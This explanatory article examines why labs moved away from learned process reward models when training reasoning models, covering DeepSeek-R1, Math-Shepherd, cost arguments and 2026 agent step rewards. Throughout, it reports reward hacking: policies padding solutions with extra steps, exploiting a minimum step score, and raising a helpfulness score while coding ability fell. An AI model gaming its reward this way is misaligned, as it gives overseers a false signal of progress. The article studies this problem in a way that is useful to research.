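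The verified step rewards would need the most compute. If each solution has ten steps and the run samples eight continuations after each step, 300 training steps with 512 solutions per training step would need about 12 million continuations, roughly twice as many as Setlur and colleagues used to label the data for one PAV. They suggest measuring the prover's success directly like this in future work, because it would avoid the PAV's errors.

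Researchers could then repeat the two step-reward runs, adding up success rates instead of changes in success rate. If the policy trained on verified rates also learned to add unnecessary steps, that would show that summing step rewards can cause step inflation without a learned reward model.

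## Why did many laboratories stop training against learned process rewards?

Laboratories probably stopped mainly because checking final answers worked very well on its own. PRMs were also expensive to build and retrain, easy for the model to exploit in long training runs, and hard to apply to reasoning without clear steps. However, there is little public evidence that many laboratories stopped. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried PRMs while developing its reasoning model R1 and explained why it dropped them, but other developers mostly describe only what they used or disclose too little to tell. In 2026, step rewards returned in research on agents (models that carry out tasks through a series of actions), usually alongside a check of the result.

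### Early results favoured step scores

In 2023, Wang and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter policies with PPO, using rewards from either the *Math-Shepherd* PRM or an ORM. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Training | LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | LLaMA2-7B, MATH | Mistral-7B, GSM8K | Mistral-7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 66.6 | 19.2 | 77.9 | 28.6 |
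| Fine-tuning on the policy's own selected solutions | 68.5 | 19.9 | 79.0 | 29.9 |
| PPO with an ORM | 70.8 | 20.8 | 81.8 | 31.3 |
| PPO with the PRM | 73.2 | 21.6 | 84.1 | 33.0 |

The process reward model beat the outcome reward model by 0.8 to 2.4 points and did no visible harm. But the comparison didn't include reinforcement learning on verified answers, which later became the standard method. The maximum length was only 512 tokens, which left little room for padding.

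A second experiment by Wang and colleagues gave an early sign of trouble. They had Mistral-7B write 256 solutions to each problem, both before and after training against the PRM, and compared three ways of choosing an answer.

| Method of choosing | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after | MATH-500, before | MATH-500, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 83.9 | 87.4 | 35.1 | 42.3 |
| ORM | 86.2 | 87.6 | 36.4 | 41.3 |
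| PRM | 87.1 | 88.4 | 37.3 | 41.1 |

The PRM beat the majority vote on MATH-500 by 2.2 points before training but trailed it by 1.2 points afterwards. Wang and colleagues think the original reward model was too weak to supervise the improved policy. Exploitation of the PRM is probably not the main cause, because the ORM declined almost as much relative to the majority vote, even though this policy had never trained against the ORM. A fixed reward model can apparently become less useful just because the policy improves.

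The size of the reward model also mattered. With 7-billion-parameter models, accuracy tended to fall as the reward model had more solutions to choose from, while with 70-billion-parameter models it rose. When a small reward model judged a larger model's solutions, it did worse than a majority vote. This suggests that a laboratory training a policy with hundreds of billions of parameters would also need a very large PRM.

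In DeepSeek's February 2024 paper *DeepSeekMath*, a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained with GRPO did better with a reward for each step than with one reward per solution. Both rewards came from learned models, and the paper shows this comparison only in a chart. The main 7-billion-parameter policy improved from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, but the description of that run doesn't specify whether the reward model scored steps or whole solutions.

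DeepSeek was already dealing with outdated reward models. In another experiment, it retrained the reward model on the policy's newest solutions, mixed with 10% of older data, and then continued training the policy. Two rounds raised accuracy, with most of the gain in the first. DeepSeek listed efficient ways to build high-quality PRMs among the most important directions for future work, less than a year before it abandoned PRMs while developing R1.

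Meta used step scores more cautiously. The scores selected text for the model to imitate and were never a reward to maximize, so the model had less opportunity to exploit them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes using outcome and stepwise reward models to remove solutions with faulty intermediate steps from the fine-tuning data. For harder problems, stepwise reward models also guided a tree search over possible continuations of a solution. Meta gives no figures for how much the step scores helped.

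### DeepSeek's account

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version of the paper that September. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* lists PRMs under unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons:

- It is hard to define a fine-grained step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to determine whether an intermediate step is correct. Labels from models may not be good enough, and human labelling doesn't scale.
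- A learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes extra computing resources and complicates the whole training process.

DeepSeek still considers PRMs good at reranking finished responses and helpful for guiding a search, but it concludes that in large-scale reinforcement learning their advantages were limited compared with the computation they added. This is a milder claim than the one about inevitable hacking, because even a PRM that worked moderately well could provide too little benefit to justify the added computation.

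*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) rules out all learned rewards for reasoning tasks, whether they score individual steps or whole solutions. DeepSeek says it had found such rewards susceptible to hacking in large-scale training.

DeepSeek published no training curve or ablation (a comparison with one component changed) for its PRM attempt. The only reward-hacking curve in the *Nature* supplement is for a different reward model, which gave each response a single helpfulness score. Over about 700 training steps, that score rose while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. In R1's final training, DeepSeek still used learned preference rewards for general tasks, but only in the last 400 of the second stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use risked reward hacking.

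Without a published run, outsiders can't tell how the PRM was built, how training combined its scores, or what the policy learned to write. DeepSeek cites a 2022 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton for its claim that reward hacking is inevitable, but that study concerns reward models that score whole responses. "Inevitably" is also too strong given later evidence, since a few small policies have trained stably against PRMs for as long as researchers ran them.

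The size of the policy in the failed attempt is also unknown. DeepSeek says it made the attempt early in R1's development, when it was also experimenting with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters. Those models made no meaningful progress on AIME problems and became repetitive as their responses grew longer, so the company moved to models of 32 to 671 billion parameters. If it tested PRMs only on the smaller models, the failure is weaker evidence about training large models with PRMs than readers usually assume.

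DeepSeek cautions in the DeepSeek-R1 paper that its failure with process reward models (PRMs) doesn't mean they can't produce effective reasoning models. People who cite the paper as proof that PRMs don't work tend to omit this caveat.

### What other developers have disclosed

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi k1.5 in the same month as R1. It trained the model without PRMs, value functions or Monte Carlo tree search, and presented the simplicity of this approach as an advantage. This doesn't establish that Moonshot had tried PRMs and failed.

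Two other reasoning models of 2025 also relied on checkable answers. Alibaba trained the reasoning stage of Qwen3 on problems paired with verifiers, and Mistral rewarded Magistral for correct answers, along with its format, length and choice of language. Alibaba's Qwen group had published strong PRMs earlier that year, so it clearly knew how to build them, but this doesn't show why the company chose another reward for Qwen3.

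OpenAI has not disclosed exactly how it trained o1 or o3. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports a belief that the company uses PRMs in addition to outcome rewards, but explains that this is inferred from OpenAI's published PRM research and the o1 system card.

Published research gives people reason to expect OpenAI to use step scores. In a controlled comparison, Lightman and colleagues found that step labels produced better reward models than whole-solution labels, and that final-answer checks were the weakest source of labels. But the labels that produce the best reward model may not produce the best reward for training a policy.

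As far as is publicly known, Google and Anthropic have not said whether they used learned step scores to train their main reasoning models. DeepMind, now part of Google, compared step and outcome supervision in 2022, which is weak evidence about how Google trains its products years later.

| Model | Role of learned step scores | Status |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath, 1.3 billion parameters (2024) | Reward in reinforcement learning | Used in an experiment |
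| Llama 3 (2024) | Filtering data and guiding search | Used, but not as a reward |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | None in the final training | Tried and dropped |
| Kimi k1.5 (2025) | None | Not used |
| Qwen3 and Magistral (2025) | None among the main reasoning rewards described | Unclear whether tried |
| OpenAI's o1 and o3 | Unknown | Not disclosed |
| Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude | Unknown | Not disclosed |

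Only one of these rows documents a laboratory that stopped training against learned process rewards. The developers who described their methods in 2025 did mostly build reasoning training around verified answers, but their reports don't establish that many laboratories gave up PRMs.

### Answer checks worked without step scores

For R1-Zero, the first version of R1, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a 671-billion-parameter base model. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to putting the reasoning and answer in the required format. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that average accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and that majority voting raised it to 86.7%. After that result, a PRM would have had to improve accuracy much further to justify its cost.

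The strength of the base model helps explain why so little feedback was enough. DeepSeek sampled 16 solutions to each problem. If a model solves a problem 15.6% of the time, there is a 93% chance that at least one of the 16 is correct and can be reinforced. At a 1% success rate, the chance is only 15%. Step rewards are most valuable for problems the model rarely solves, and a strong base model has fewer of these.

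Answer checks cover fewer tasks than PRMs, however. According to the *Nature* supplement, rules resisted reward hacking well, as did language models that compare a response with a known answer. The language-model judge worked best when the answer was a phrase or a sentence, and was less suited to open-ended tasks such as long-form writing. Laboratories could drop PRMs for mathematics and programming without having a replacement for every other task.

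The timing also favours this explanation. Researchers had known about overoptimization since at least 2022, yet DeepSeek and others kept working on PRMs through 2024. The obvious change came around the start of 2025, when researchers showed that a much simpler reward could produce a leading model.

### Longer training gives hacking more time

The early successes with step rewards came under much shorter length limits than R1-Zero's. *Math-Shepherd* limited text to 512 tokens and *DeepSeekMath* to 1,024. R1-Zero's limit was 32,768 tokens per solution for most of its training and 65,536 after step 8,200.

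R1-Zero also trained for 10,400 steps, with 512 solutions in each. The PURE runs used the same number of solutions per step, and the policy trained on the minimum step score alone began to exploit it at step 270, less than 3% of the length of R1-Zero's run. The policies and problems differed, so this doesn't predict when a PRM would have failed for R1-Zero, but a PRM that lasted a few hundred steps would have been of little use.

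The drift penalty would not have helped much. Its coefficient was only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. The penalty therefore measured only recent drift, and the policy could move as far from its starting point as the reward allowed. This setup is reasonable when a program checks the answers, because the check works equally well on any style of reasoning, but a fixed PRM does not.

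Words associated with reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", became five to seven times as frequent during R1-Zero's training, according to DeepSeek's *Nature* supplement. "Wait" hardly appeared early on, was occasional between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. A PRM trained on solutions from the first few thousand steps would have had very few examples of this kind of reasoning to learn from.

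### The cost of labels grows with length

Retraining the PRM could in principle keep it up to date, but each round needs new step labels. Suppose a developer uses the *Math-Shepherd* method, with eight continuations from every step, and each continuation is as long as the part of the solution it replaces. For a solution with $K$ equal steps, the continuations contain

$$8\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{K-k}{K}=4(K-1)$$

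times as much text as the solution itself. That is 36 times as much for a 10-step solution and 396 times as much for one with 100 steps. If R1-Zero's solutions had 100 steps each, labelling just 10,000 of them would have taken about three-quarters as much generated text as the entire training run.

This would have been a serious expense for a project as economical as DeepSeek's. The company puts the total cost of R1 at 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at rental prices, of which R1-Zero accounts for about two-thirds. (These figures leave out the cost of training the base model.)

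Labelling costs alone can't explain the shift. A language model can judge steps without sampling any continuations, and PRIME learns token rewards from final answers. Both methods have weaknesses, but a laboratory that considered PRMs essential could have paid for them. Cost mattered mainly because laboratories could get good results by checking answers, which cost almost nothing.

### Long reasoning has no obvious steps

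A solution to a grade-school math problem divides naturally into lines, each usually right or wrong. A long reasoning text contains guesses, abandoned approaches and corrections. Developers can still split it at line breaks, as PURE did, but the pieces are harder to score.

Suppose the baker's solution read "24 − 9 = 14. Wait, that should be 15", and then continued correctly. A PRM that judges correctness should mark the first statement as wrong. If training uses the minimum step score as the return, the solution gets a low return even though the policy found and fixed its mistake. Under the convention of labelling every step after the first major error incorrect, the correction would be labelled incorrect too. Training with such labels could discourage the self-checking that became more common as R1-Zero improved.

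A PRM that predicts success avoids some of this, because its score can recover after the correction. But success becomes harder to predict as solutions get longer, because the policy is more likely to revise or contradict what it wrote earlier, which makes the early text a weaker predictor of the result. DeepSeek makes this argument about the value model in PPO, which also estimates the final reward from an unfinished solution.

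An experiment in the *Nature* supplement fits this argument. DeepSeek compared GRPO with PPO on MATH, using a 16-billion-parameter model. In PPO, $\lambda$ determines how much each token's advantage depends on the value model's estimates at later points in the solution rather than on the final reward. At the usual value of 0.95, a reward 100 tokens later has a weight of $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, so the estimates dominate. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at this setting, but nearly matched it with $\lambda$ set to 1, which gives the final reward its full weight.

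The value model was not a PRM, and its estimates may have been poor for other reasons. Still, the result shows that relying on learned estimates for unfinished solutions can make training worse even without reward hacking.

DeepSeek had similar trouble with Monte Carlo tree search, the other failure it listed. The search divided answers into smaller parts and used a value model to decide which ones to continue. DeepSeek found it hard to train a value model that was accurate at this level of detail, so the policy didn't keep improving from one round to the next. Search guided by an already trained value model could still improve answers at inference time, and DeepSeek likewise considered PRMs useful for reranking.

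Laboratories probably stopped mainly because answer checks worked well enough that the other problems were not worth solving. Reward hacking is the explanation with the best experimental support, but most of that support comes from academic runs with small policies. The difficulty of defining steps is the least tested explanation, although it became more important as solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to tens of thousands.

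### Step rewards return for agents

Several papers from 2026 use step rewards to train agents. The objection about defining steps is weaker for agents, because their work already consists of separate actions. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), which covers data-analysis agents, defines a step as one piece of reasoning, the action it leads to, and the result the agent observes.

Agents also need intermediate feedback more. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) argues that when the only reward comes at the end of a long task, most of the agent's turns get no supervision of their own. It cites an earlier project, RLAnything, in which combining step scores with outcome rewards consistently worked better than outcome rewards alone for agents that operated graphical interfaces, played text games or wrote code.

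In *OpenClaw-RL*, the reward for an action is

$$o+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}r_i$$

where $o$ is the outcome reward for the whole attempt and $r_1,\ldots,r_m$ are separate judgements of that one action by a PRM. Dividing by $m$ averages repeated judgements of the same action, so it is not a way of normalizing for the number of steps. Training then compares actions that occur at the same position in different attempts, such as every attempt's fifth action.

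This design removes the incentive for step inflation described earlier, provided that training doesn't add the rewards of later actions to an action's own reward, because an extra action at the end then can't raise the reward for an earlier one. If only one attempt reaches a thirtieth action, that action also has nothing to be compared with, so it should have little effect on the update. However, comparing actions by position is crude, because the fifth action in one attempt may have a completely different purpose from the fifth in another.

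The PRM also has better evidence than an ordinary mathematics PRM, because it scores each action together with the state that follows. Its score can therefore reflect whether a command produced an error or changed nothing.

*Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) likewise generates its step rewards after an attempt is complete. It uses them to adjust the GRPO advantages of a 7-billion-parameter agent that operates desktop software, giving the process advantage a weight of 0.5. The drift penalty has a coefficient of 0.1, a hundred times R1-Zero's, which should keep the agent closer to behaviour that the reward model can evaluate.

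*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) trains a 27-billion-parameter agent with rewards for larger stages of work and a binary outcome reward. The paper follows one task, regex-chess, through four versions of the agent.

| Version of the agent | Outcome reward | Stages judged successful |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | −1 | 2 of 8 |
| Training step 40 | −1 | 4 of 7 |
| Training step 80 | −1 | 5 of 6 |
| Training step 120 | Task solved | 5 of 5 |

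The outcome reward can't distinguish the first three versions, while the stage rewards show steady progress. The number of stages also fell, whereas step inflation would have raised it. But the researchers chose this task as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the stage rewards are right or whether other tasks follow the same pattern.

The newer process rewards mostly judge actions with visible results, whereas the PRMs of 2023 scored lines of mathematical text. Three of the four papers describe training or evaluating a policy in settings where the task's outcome is also available. *Lean4AgenticRL* describes its process rewards as verifiable, which makes them even less like a purely learned score.

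The old risks remain where a model assigns the scores. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* notes that developers typically add or average step scores, and padding can exploit both methods. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published in August 2026, still warns that a policy rewarded for plausible-looking steps may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. It also warns that combining process and outcome rewards complicates calibration and can produce conflicting signals.

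The agents with known sizes in these papers have 7 and 27 billion parameters, and the papers don't show what developers use to train the strongest current models. Researchers are actively working with step rewards again, but that isn't evidence that the leading laboratories use them as standard practice.

### Grading whole proofs

DeepSeek returned to learned rewards for mathematics in November 2025 with DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language. A proof has no short final answer to compare with a known one, so the company trained a language model as a verifier. The verifier reads a complete proof, describes any problems and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. A separate check assesses whether those problems are real, which discourages the verifier from inventing faults to justify a low score.

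The verifier is a learned reward for reasoning, but it differs from earlier process reward models because it examines the steps and then gives one score to the whole proof. A policy therefore can't collect more reward by adding steps. In that respect the verifier resembles a generative outcome reward model. It can still make mistakes that a policy could learn to exploit.

DeepSeek also took on the work of maintaining a learned reward, which it had given as a reason for avoiding such rewards in R1. As the proof-writing model improved, the company used more computation to check difficult new proofs and trained the verifier further on the results. It did this for a task with no answer to check, which supports the view that PRMs were unnecessary for R1 more because answers could be checked than because learned rewards had a fatal flaw.
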